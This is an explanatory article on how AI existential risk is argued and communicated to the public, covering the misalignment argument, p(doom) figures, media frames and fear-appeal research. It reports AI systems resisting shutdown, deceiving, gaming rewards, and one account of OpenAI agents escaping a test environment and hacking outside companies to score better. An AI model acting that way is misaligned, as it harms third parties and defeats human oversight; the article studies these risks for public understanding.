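# Communicating AI existential risk to the public: framing, fear appeals and fiction

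## What the warnings say and who gives them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Nuclear war and pandemics are familiar candidates. Since the mid-twentieth century, a few scientists have warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) is another. Many more people have joined them since 2023, including some of the most cited AI researchers and the heads of companies that build the most advanced systems. They have made their case through open letters, books, interviews, videos and fiction. Other prominent scientists think the warnings are wrong, and some critics think they do harm whether or not they are right.

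### The argument, step by step

"AI could kill everyone" is the last link of a chain, and a listener who wants to judge it has to judge the links. One of the fuller statements for lay readers is MIRI's *The Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, put on its website in February 2025. In outline the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at almost every cognitive task, a condition that writers on the subject call superintelligence. The human level is not a natural stopping point. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went in three days from no knowledge of the game to a strength no human player could match. And a system that can do AI research can help to improve its own successor.
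2. The goals of such a system may not be the ones its makers intended. The field's word for this is misalignment. Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They write a learning procedure, which adjusts the system until its visible behaviour scores well, and more than one goal can lie behind the same good behaviour.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gather resources and to resist being stopped, because a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence: power is an instrument, and many different goals converge on it.
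4. Humans could then lose control for good. They might die because the system removed them as obstacles, or merely because it put the land, energy and air they depend on to some other use.

The argument doesn't require the system to hate anyone or feel anything. MIRI compares it to a chess program, which captures pieces because captures help it win. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a more cautious version in six premises. It also explains why anyone would build and release such a system, which short versions tend to skip. It argues that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that misaligned systems will be easier to make than aligned ones while still looking attractive to deploy.

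There are small-scale examples of the second step. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts and accepts both cases but disputes the third step. It is easy to show that power would help with many goals, but it does not follow that many agents will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument requires. Money would help most people with most of their plans, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. A system would have to be extremely misaligned to be willing to disempower humanity for the sake of its goals, and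 in Thorstad's view the usual arguments establish only that some misalignment is likely.

Thorstad also thinks the toy cases are a poor guide to modern language models, which have a fair grasp of ordinary morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI's answer to this kind of evidence is that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is about. That seems right. The refusal is evidence against the old picture of a machine too literal-minded to understand what people mean, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do with real power. On MIRI's account, no safe test could supply better evidence, because the only conclusive trial would give the system a real chance to take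 over. But the lack of a safe test does not support the warnings either, and it does not answer Thorstad's complaint that a strong claim needs a strong argument.

Official assessments also show experts divided over the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this is implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad it would be. In February 2026 the panel judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible.

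### Misuse and immediate harms

People hearing the misalignment argument for the first time often mistake it for a warning about misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. A terrorist might get help with a pathogen, for example, or a government might watch its citizens more closely. Misuse on a large enough scale could be an existential risk too, and keeping the technology in responsible hands makes sense as a remedy for it. That remedy doesn't address the misalignment argument, in which nobody wants the outcome and the builder's character hardly matters. MIRI holds that a superintelligence would be as deadly if a democracy built it as if a dictatorship did. A listener who confuses the two risks may decide that the right country should build it first, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI is asking for.

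Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, deception, job loss and harm to children. Human extinction has no victims to interview or cases to count, as these harms do, so the public has to judge the argument on its merits or rely on the authority of whoever presents it. The two subjects overlap somewhat. Bengio told the British magazine New Humanist that current models show early signs of being able to deceive and to act to preserve themselves. Someone worried about immediate harms will see a deceptive chatbot as a faulty product, while someone worried about extinction will see it as early evidence for steps two and three.

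### p(doom)

Speakers often summarize the whole chain as a single number, p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke, among AI researchers and an online community of self-described rationalists. It reached the newspapers in 2023.

A p(doom) expresses how strongly somebody believes something, although it looks like a statistic. An insurer can say that a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year because it has records of a great many houses, but nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Careful authors acknowledge this. Carlsmith, for example, calls his inputs "rough subjective credences" and multiplies them to reach about 5 per cent by 2070, a figure he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. The result of such a multiplication depends heavily on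 temperament, so two people who have read the same papers and disagree only mildly about each step can reach very different totals. With six premises, each conditional on the ones before, someone who gives each 60 per cent ends up just under 5 per cent, while someone who gives each 90 per cent ends up at 53 per cent.

The figures also answer different questions, as the following sample shows. New Humanist reports those for Hinton, Amodei, LeCun and the survey.

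| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 30 years, without strong regulation |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% | AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey (median) | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years |
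| Carlsmith, in 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Extinction | If governments make no aggressive near-term response |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | Well below 1% | "Doom" in general | None given |

Press reports can lose details of the estimates. New Humanist presents the survey median as the risk if superintelligence arrives, but the survey asked about future advances in AI generally, which is an easier condition to meet. One person may also give different figures. Hinton has said that he would tell governments 10 per cent over 20 years, and on another occasion that he puts the risk above 50 per cent. The higher figure is his own impression, before he allows for the views of colleagues who disagree with him. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, answered in 2023 with a range of 10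 to 90 per cent, which is probably the most candid of these answers but too wide to be of much use to a newspaper.

### Who gives the warnings, and what they ask for

Academic scientists give the warnings most of their authority. They include Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook and told a United States Senate hearing in 2023 that the risks ran up to human extinction. These scientists mainly want government to act. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for expert, fast-moving agencies that would concentrate on the few most powerful systems and leave low-risk uses and research alone. The public's role is to apply pressure, and Bengio told New Humanist that public awareness was one of the most important factors in managing catastrophic risk.

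Research and campaign groups ask for a wider range of things. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the specialised hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance how to order a shutdown. According to a profile by the Future of Life Institute (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to bring advanced AI about sooner, but changed course when he realised how hard it would be to give a machine the right values. In a one-sentence statement in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, asked the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, but did not say how. The Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from several technologies, asked AI laboratories in the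 same year to pause for at least six months. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands, wants ordinary people to demonstrate and contact their representatives in support of an international treaty. ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators directly and gives the public ready-made ways to write to them.

Company leaders' aims are harder to pin down, since they build the technology they warn about. Anthropic's official position is that people should assume future systems are extremely dangerous until proven otherwise. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he has sounded more hopeful since. Some leaders call for urgent global action. New Humanist also notes that company leaders tend to trust their own future superintelligence and fear everyone else's. Elon Musk, for example,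 accused Google DeepMind in 2016 of wanting one mind to rule the world, and now says his own company can be trusted with superintelligence. Listeners are expected to believe both that the danger is real and that the speaker is fit to handle it.

Employees who leave these companies give a narrower warning, more about how the companies behave than about theory. Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and said that the company was cutting corners on safety and giving his team too few resources. Former employees can report what outsiders cannot see, and in effect they ask the public and its representatives not to rely on a company's own assurances. The categories overlap, since Hinton is an academic who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

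### From Wiener to the insiders of 2026

The worry that machines will come to dominate mankind is older than the computer. Muehlhauser (2012) begins his timeline of the idea in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler expressed it in print.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first prominent scientist of the computer age to campaign publicly about the risk from machines, with a popular book in 1950 and then the paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He thought the public took false comfort in the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and he countered with the example of draughts programs that beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He was already making the second step of the modern argument when he explained the danger with fairy tales about wishes that come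 true too literally, and with a bottle factory whose machinery follows the instruction to maximise output until unsold bottles bankrupt the owner.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good later changed his mind, much as Yudkowsky did. In an unread biographical note of 1998, he wrote that "survival" should probably be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping. The documentary-maker James Barrat describes the note in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013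 book *Our Final Invention*.

Barrat wrote for general readers. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached both general readers and the technology industry with *Superintelligence*, a dense academic book. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant and work out later how to tame it. The book became a bestseller, and Musk told his followers that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

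In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the open statements on pausing AI and on extinction. In 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *AI 2027* told a story, with dates, of how a takeover might unfold. In September 2026, warnings came from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. A researcher resigned with a public statement that AI could kill everyone, and the company's alignment lead put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

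### Three disputed questions

The soundness of the argument is a matter for computer scientists and philosophers. Whether it is wise to put it to the public, and in what words, depends on other things, including whether people believe the warnings. Someone may follow all four steps of the argument and still dismiss the conclusion as science fiction.

Believing that AI is dangerous does not necessarily lead people to act. Large crowds have protested about climate change and nuclear weapons, but New Humanist found only a few small pavement protests about superintelligence, even as more people told pollsters they were worried. Part of the reason may be that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could also bring cures and wealth.

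Critics fear that warnings about AI existential risk draw attention away from harms already happening, frighten people into despair or violence, push governments into hasty and illiberal laws, or advertise the technology's power to the people who most want to own it.

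## The frames used to describe the danger

The full argument that AI is an existential risk takes pages to explain, and most people who warn the public get a headline or half a minute on television. They may lead with the chance that everyone dies, the companies responsible, or the law they want, and each choice will give audiences a different idea of the problem. Communication researchers call such a choice a frame.

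A widely used definition comes from Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*. To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular understanding of it. Entman lists four things a frame can do:

1. define the problem, by setting out what somebody or something is doing and at what cost;
2. name the cause;
3. pass moral judgement on whoever or whatever is responsible;
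4. recommend a remedy and predict what it will achieve.

Entman's example of a complete frame is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters presented civil wars abroad as a problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side. Many frames leave out some of these elements, and Entman thinks the omissions can guide an audience as much as the contents do.

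He illustrates the power of wording with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. When they described the same two programmes by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600), only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

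That result applies only partly to AI. The two descriptions of the disease programmes were equivalent, but frames for AI mostly make different claims, so someone who changes their mind after hearing one may have learned something. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove the frame influenced anyone, because people bring their own habits of thought to what they read.

### One sentence, four functions

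The best-known warning about AI is a single sentence, published in May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they placed it beside other dangers to whole societies, giving pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

| Function | Words that perform it | What they leave open |
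|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | "risk of extinction" | How likely it is, and when |
| Naming the cause | "from AI" | Which systems, who builds them, and whether they act on their own or on someone's orders |
| Passing moral judgement | "should be a global priority" | Whether anyone has done wrong |
| Recommending a remedy | "mitigating" | Any actual measure, and who should take it |

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk defines only the problem in any detail. The cause it gives, "from AI", could mean a superintelligence with its own goals or a terrorist using a chatbot. Its judgement concerns how the world should rank its priorities, and it blames nobody. Its remedy, "mitigating", names an aim but no way of achieving it.

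The statement's gaps probably helped it attract signatures. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, could sign without conceding that their companies should do anything differently, and professors who thought the companies should change could sign too. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might overcome this and open up discussion. The statement didn't need to propose a remedy for that purpose, but without one it gave no help to readers who wanted to know what to do next.

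The press release filled some of the gaps. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for guardrails and new institutions, and for global action on the scale of past efforts to prevent nuclear war. Its headline also changed the message from the ranking of priorities that the signatories had endorsed to a claim about the size of the danger: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

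### Pandemics and nuclear war, and the people who objected

Most people already leave pandemics and nuclear war to governments and international bodies, and think they are worth spending money on even in years when nothing happens. Naming AI alongside them suggests that it should be treated the same way. Hendrycks argued that it was not too early to prepare for AI, since the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries could cooperate over AI because they had done so over nuclear weapons.

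Comparing AI to a warhead or a virus doesn't convey the misalignment argument very well. A warhead does nothing until somebody launches it, so people who think of AI this way will want to keep it out of the wrong hands, which addresses misuse rather than misalignment. A virus is a closer comparison because it spreads without anyone wanting it to, but it doesn't make plans or try to stop doctors from fighting it, as a misaligned AI might do with the people trying to control it.

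The comparison also prompts people to rank the three dangers, and some put AI last. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. It then recruited 1,101 more American adults through Prolific, an online survey panel, and asked them whether they agreed with the statement and why. One researcher sorted the explanations from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. Each explanation could count under several themes.

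| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, usually because it lacks sentience or emotion | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

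Many of the people in the top row objected that nuclear war or a pandemic, the statement's own comparisons, would be worse than AI. Others named climate change, which the statement leaves out. These people were rejecting the ranking, and some of them might still support action on AI. The group is also small, at about 123 people (36 per cent of 342), or 11 per cent of everyone surveyed. Respondents below the median age raised the objection more often than older ones (43 per cent against 28 per cent), though Rethink Priorities had not set out to test this and wants a larger study to confirm it. Adding climate change to the list might have won over some younger people, but it might also have annoyed people on the right, or people on the left who would think it belittled climate change.

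The "not yet" answers are odder. Many respondents seemed to think it obvious that nobody needs to worry about extinction from AI today if AI cannot cause it today, without adding that this will stay true or that there will be time to react. Few people would reason this way about saving for retirement. AI's capabilities have also changed a good deal since 2023, so this answer may have changed more than the others.

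Only about ten people in the sample dismissed the statement as science fiction, a reaction campaigners often fear. The true number may be higher because, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, people do not always know why they reject an idea. Someone who has seen too many films about robots may just say that "AI will not cause extinction". Rethink Priorities also did not weight the sample to match the population, and half of the people who disagreed were 30 or younger.

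### A new species

Speakers who want to emphasise the system's goals often describe AI as a rival species. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas' survival now depends on us. Hendrycks developed an evolutionary version in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competing companies and armed forces will keep and copy whichever systems are best at gaining influence and replacing people, so selfish systems will spread even if nobody intends it.

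Listeners need no technical knowledge to follow the gorilla comparison. They know what has happened to less intelligent animals, and that people mostly harm gorillas by clearing forest for other purposes, not out of hatred. The comparison is also a fair reply to people who assume that humans will stay in control of AI because they built it, since coming first did not help the gorillas.

But it brings in ideas about living things that may not apply to AI. Animals fear death and compete for territory because they evolved to, and people disagree about whether training gives an AI system anything similar. A listener may decide that AI would have to be alive or conscious to be dangerous, and then dismiss the danger because it is neither. The people in Rethink Priorities' "not capable" row did roughly this.

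AI professionals disagree about this too. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed some of them, identified by pseudonyms, about how they make sense of the technology. "Raymond" pictured AI as a species. He said that the plan to build something more powerful than people and keep it obedient was like slavery, and predicted that it would turn out as badly. "Ryan", a researcher at a leading AI company, thought that nobody could put themselves in the place of a system with no inner life, and that such systems probably had no overarching goal.

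The species comparison conveys the problem and its cause well, but it is weak on blame and remedy. Nobody is to blame for natural selection. The obvious remedy is not to create the new species, but listeners may equally conclude that all species eventually go extinct and that nothing can be done about it.

### Stated odds

A bare probability of extinction defines the size of the problem but serves none of Entman's other functions. Speakers usually add something to it. In February, Stuart Russell compared it with a nuclear safety standard, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He said that European nuclear power plants have to keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction from their technology at 10 to 20 per cent, and engineers inside them had told him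 60 or 70. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

The reported arithmetic is wrong. Even certain extinction would be only 10 million times as likely as an event with one chance in 10 million. A factor of 10 to 50 million would fit a limit of one in 100 million and stated risks of 10 to 50 per cent, so the reported limit may be missing a zero. The comparison also sets a yearly limit against a personal estimate that covers no stated period. These problems do little to weaken Russell's point, since a risk a million times the limit would still be bad enough to support it. Unlike the number alone, the nuclear comparison implies that the industry is behaving in a way no regulator would tolerate elsewhere, and that the remedy is a legal safety limit.

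Headlines that quote the odds of an AI catastrophe can leave out important qualifications. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had left Google DeepMind in June, spoke at a conference in New Delhi. NDTV headlined its report *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reported the same one in three as the chance of extinction or of a catastrophic derailment of civilisation, and noted that Turner had called it an intuitive judgement, not the output of a formal model. The NDTV headline therefore described a worse outcome, and made the estimate look more rigorous, than he seems to have intended.

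Turner also said that the figure "depends on what we do next". This qualification is important because people tend to treat a probability like a weather forecast, as something they can prepare for but not change.

### A race that has to slow down

The race frame shifts attention from the machines to the people building them. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not. The letter has since collected 31,810 signatures.

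The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause performs all four functions of a frame. The problem is profound risk to society, the cause is the race to develop AI, the fault lies in a failure to plan with the care the technology deserves, and the remedy is a pause with a stated minimum length. The institute also answered the objection that progress cannot be stopped, by pointing out that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies.

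Everyone in a race can excuse themselves by saying they would slow down if the others did. Journalists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. People who see AI companies this way will expect little from appeals to conscience and will look for an enforceable agreement.

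Describing AI development as a race also implies that someone will win. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that American laboratories would then lose to China, which is a natural conclusion for anyone who accepts that there is a race and cares who wins. Critics say that race talk therefore speeds up development.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a second letter on the same theme, titled "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman told an interviewer afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden.

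The letter is much milder than the one from 2023, which told the laboratories to stop. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it, and reproduced its opening. The letter starts with the dramatically better future that AI could help create, then raises the concern that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with effects on the speed of progress that are hard to predict. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), it asks Washington to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company can endorse this request for the means of slowing down and still carry on as before.

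News outlets reported the signatories' request differently. Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they wanted tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported in its headline and first sentence that they were calling for a slowdown, though its second sentence mentioned the tools.

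"Pace" is easily confused with "pause" because the words sound alike, but it commits nobody to stopping. Entman notes that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks seeming less credible, and "pace the frontier" may be becoming such a term. By October, Turner was using it for his own programme, which NDTV Profit describes as slowing and licensing the largest training runs and monitoring large-scale computing capacity, while smaller firms carry on. In their letter, as quoted, the employees ask for much less.

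### Tobacco, oil and AI

Turner also used the corporate misconduct frame in his New Delhi speech. He said that tobacco companies had lied about lung cancer and oil companies about climate change, "and now part of big AI says these risks are fake".

An audience that knows those two stories can infer that the danger is real, and that people inside the industry know it but deny it because they make money from the product. The audience can also infer the remedy, since nobody would let a cigarette maker certify its own cigarettes. Turner wants independent auditors with real access to advanced systems, and a duty to report incidents in which companies may have lost control of one. Listeners can agree without understanding misalignment, as long as they believe that large companies lie about their products, which most people are easily persuaded of.

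The analogy fits some companies better than others. Tobacco firms denied the harm for decades, but Anthropic gave 94 of the 335 pages in its stock market flotation prospectus to warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, so the warnings may reflect legal duty as much as candour, but they hardly conceal the danger. Turner's phrase "part of" leaves room for this difference between companies.

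Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". This charge of recklessness suits such a company better, because a company can be reckless in full view of the public. Tobacco is a poor precedent for it, and a closer one would be a builder who publishes the fire risk and then leaves out the fire escapes.

The evidence also differs, since doctors could count the smokers who died of lung cancer. When Turner compares the two, he assumes that the risk from AI is established, which is what the sceptics dispute.

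The frame that technology companies lie to make money can also undermine warnings about AI, because it suggests that the companies' talk of world-ending power may be a sales pitch. Anthis and colleagues describe the "marketing ploy" as a ready-made way to dismiss alarming claims about AI, and say people find it convincing after scandals such as that of Theranos, the blood-testing company that exaggerated what its machines could do.

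### Slow accumulation

All the frames so far can leave people imagining a single disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which AI does many smaller kinds of damage that reinforce one another. Manipulation erodes trust, surveillance and insecurity spread, and economies and political institutions weaken. Society could survive any one of these, but together they make it so fragile that a shock it would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

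This frame requires people to believe much less. They don't have to picture a superintelligence, and if they object that the danger hasn't arrived yet, the reply is that the process has already started. The frame might also suit the respondents to Rethink Priorities' survey who doubted that AI would cause extinction but saw grounds for concern about other risks. It lets them see immediate harms and existential risk as early and late stages of one problem. The remedy is largely ordinary regulation that many people want anyway, covering harms such as bias, fraud and surveillance.

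The accumulative account also has drawbacks. With so many causes, there is no obvious culprit and no single thing to demand. The last step, from a badly damaged society to a permanently ruined one, is the hardest to support, and an audience may miss it and hear only a familiar list of complaints about technology. If those who fear a sudden takeover are right, a country could regulate every present harm well and still lose control of a superintelligence. The accumulative account describes a different danger, so it is not a gentler way of stating the misalignment argument.

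### How common the existential frame is

The largest recent attempt to map these frames is a study by Anthis and colleagues, published in October 2026. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 that mention AI or related terms, and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, up to April 2023. A program represented each word as a point in a space where words used in similar ways lie close together, and looked for clusters. The researchers named the clusters and used them as prompts in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

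The researchers named one cluster in the Twitter posts "Existential Risk". The words nearest its centre were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". A cluster in the newspapers, which they called "X-risk Campaigns", had "doomsday" close to its centre, but also "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop", which suggests that much of it concerned the campaign against killer robots. These clusters contain less than frames in Entman's sense, because they show which words are used together but not who is blamed or what is recommended. The researchers treat them as building blocks that speakers combine.

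Anthis and colleagues chart how often the words of selected clusters appeared over time, but they do not calculate what share of AI coverage uses the existential frame. The frame appears alongside many other topics in their results, and the clusters they group as social issues include bias, job replacement, misinformation, online hate, mental health and European law. Their Twitter data end a month before the extinction statement came out, so they miss the period when the frame became best known. On this evidence, existential risk is an established part of the debate about AI, but it is unclear whether it dominates the news or is marginal.

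Earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues review support this. Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, together with hope for its benefits in fields such as health care. Gilardi and colleagues proposed four narratives for AI news: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of the two, and effective accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible.

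The interviews give some idea of how people in the industry respond to these frames, though the participants were English speakers recruited through LinkedIn and do not represent the profession. When they talked about harm, they mentioned racial bias, the environmental impact of computing and the power of large technology companies. Those who engaged with moral questions tended to stress only the benefits or only the risks. One software engineer said he switches off completely whenever he hears "catastrophic" or any other big-sounding word.

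## How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Psychologists have mostly studied fear appeals about smoking, unsafe sex and disease. In 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defences against messages that make people anxious. Some people stop paying attention, like the software engineer who stops listening at the word "catastrophic". Some become hostile to the speaker and reject the argument. Others avoid the subject afterwards, by forgetting what they heard or telling themselves it doesn't matter. Later theories have tried to explain why the same warning can make one person defensive and prompt another to see a doctor.

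### Witte's model

The communication researcher Kim Witte offered an explanation in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, and named it the extended parallel process model. One of the parallel processes is danger control, in which people try to deal with the threat. The other is fear control, in which they try to deal with how the threat makes them feel. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) sets out the steps:

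1. People judge the threat by asking how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider what they could do about it. They ask whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't cover this, they rely on experience and on what they already believe.
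3. People who think they can avert the threat control the danger. They change their attitudes, plans or behaviour as the message recommends.
4. People who think they can't avert it control their fear. They deny the threat, avoid thinking about it, or get angry with whoever they think is manipulating them.

Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or only their fear of it. Witte calls the level at which perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy the critical point. Someone moderately confident in the remedy will do more as the warnings get more frightening, then suddenly give up. A campaigner who sees a mild warning work and concludes that a stronger one will work better may push the audience past that point.

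Two of Witte's examples show people at different stages. In 1988 the American authorities told 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but few people bothered, because they thought their own homes had less radon than average and so did not get past the first stage. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. These people already took the threat seriously and wanted to know about the remedy.

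### Scoring a warning

Witte also proposed a score to show which process is under way in an audience. Researchers ask people to rate the two parts of threat and the two parts of efficacy, put the ratings on a common scale, and subtract:

score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

A positive score predicts danger control and a negative score predicts fear control. Witte illustrates the calculation with plain ratings from 1 to 7, two for each part, and the same method works for a warning about AI. Suppose one version says only that companies are building machines that could kill everyone within 20 years. A second version adds that governments could prevent this by monitoring the specialised chips the work requires, much as they monitor nuclear material, and that writing to a legislator takes five minutes and makes a difference. The ratings here are invented.

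| Ratings by one reader | Warning without a remedy | Warning with a credible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Severity | 7 + 7 | 7 + 7 |
| **Threat** | **24** | **24** |
| Response efficacy | 2 + 2 | 6 + 6 |
| Self-efficacy | 1 + 2 | 7 + 6 |
| **Efficacy** | **7** | **25** |
| **Score** | **−17** | **+1** |

The second version is just as frightening as the first, but the model predicts, by a thin margin, that this reader will act on it. If the reader agrees that the letter is easy to write but doubts that governments would ever monitor the chips, response efficacy drops back to 2 + 2 and the score to −7. Making the letter even easier to send would hardly help, because the reader already rates self-efficacy close to the maximum.

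Subtracting threat from efficacy makes sense only for people who already see a threat. A reader who thinks AI is harmless might give threat ratings that add up to only 8. With efficacy at 25, that reader scores +17, the best result so far, although under the model someone who sees no threat will do nothing. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) reports a related objection. If a danger has no chance of happening, does no harm or is beyond anyone's control, the motivation to act should be nil, so some researchers would multiply the parts together.

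Putting the ratings on a common scale also sets the average score of any sample at zero, so roughly half the people will usually score negative, however calm or terrified the group is as a whole. The score can show who in an audience is more likely to be in denial, but not whether most of the audience is.

Witte tried the score on two groups of students, one of 40 and one of 146, who had read a message about preventing AIDS. In the smaller group, students with positive scores had more favorable attitudes toward condoms, but the difference in their intentions to use them could easily have been due to chance. She called the results preliminary. Nearly everyone rated AIDS as extremely serious, so to measure severity she had to ask students to rank it among other ways to die, such as drowning and torture. Almost everyone would presumably give human extinction the top rating too, so differences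 in how threatened people feel by AI would come mainly from how likely they think extinction is.

### What the experiments found

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have tested whether fear appeals work. They report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

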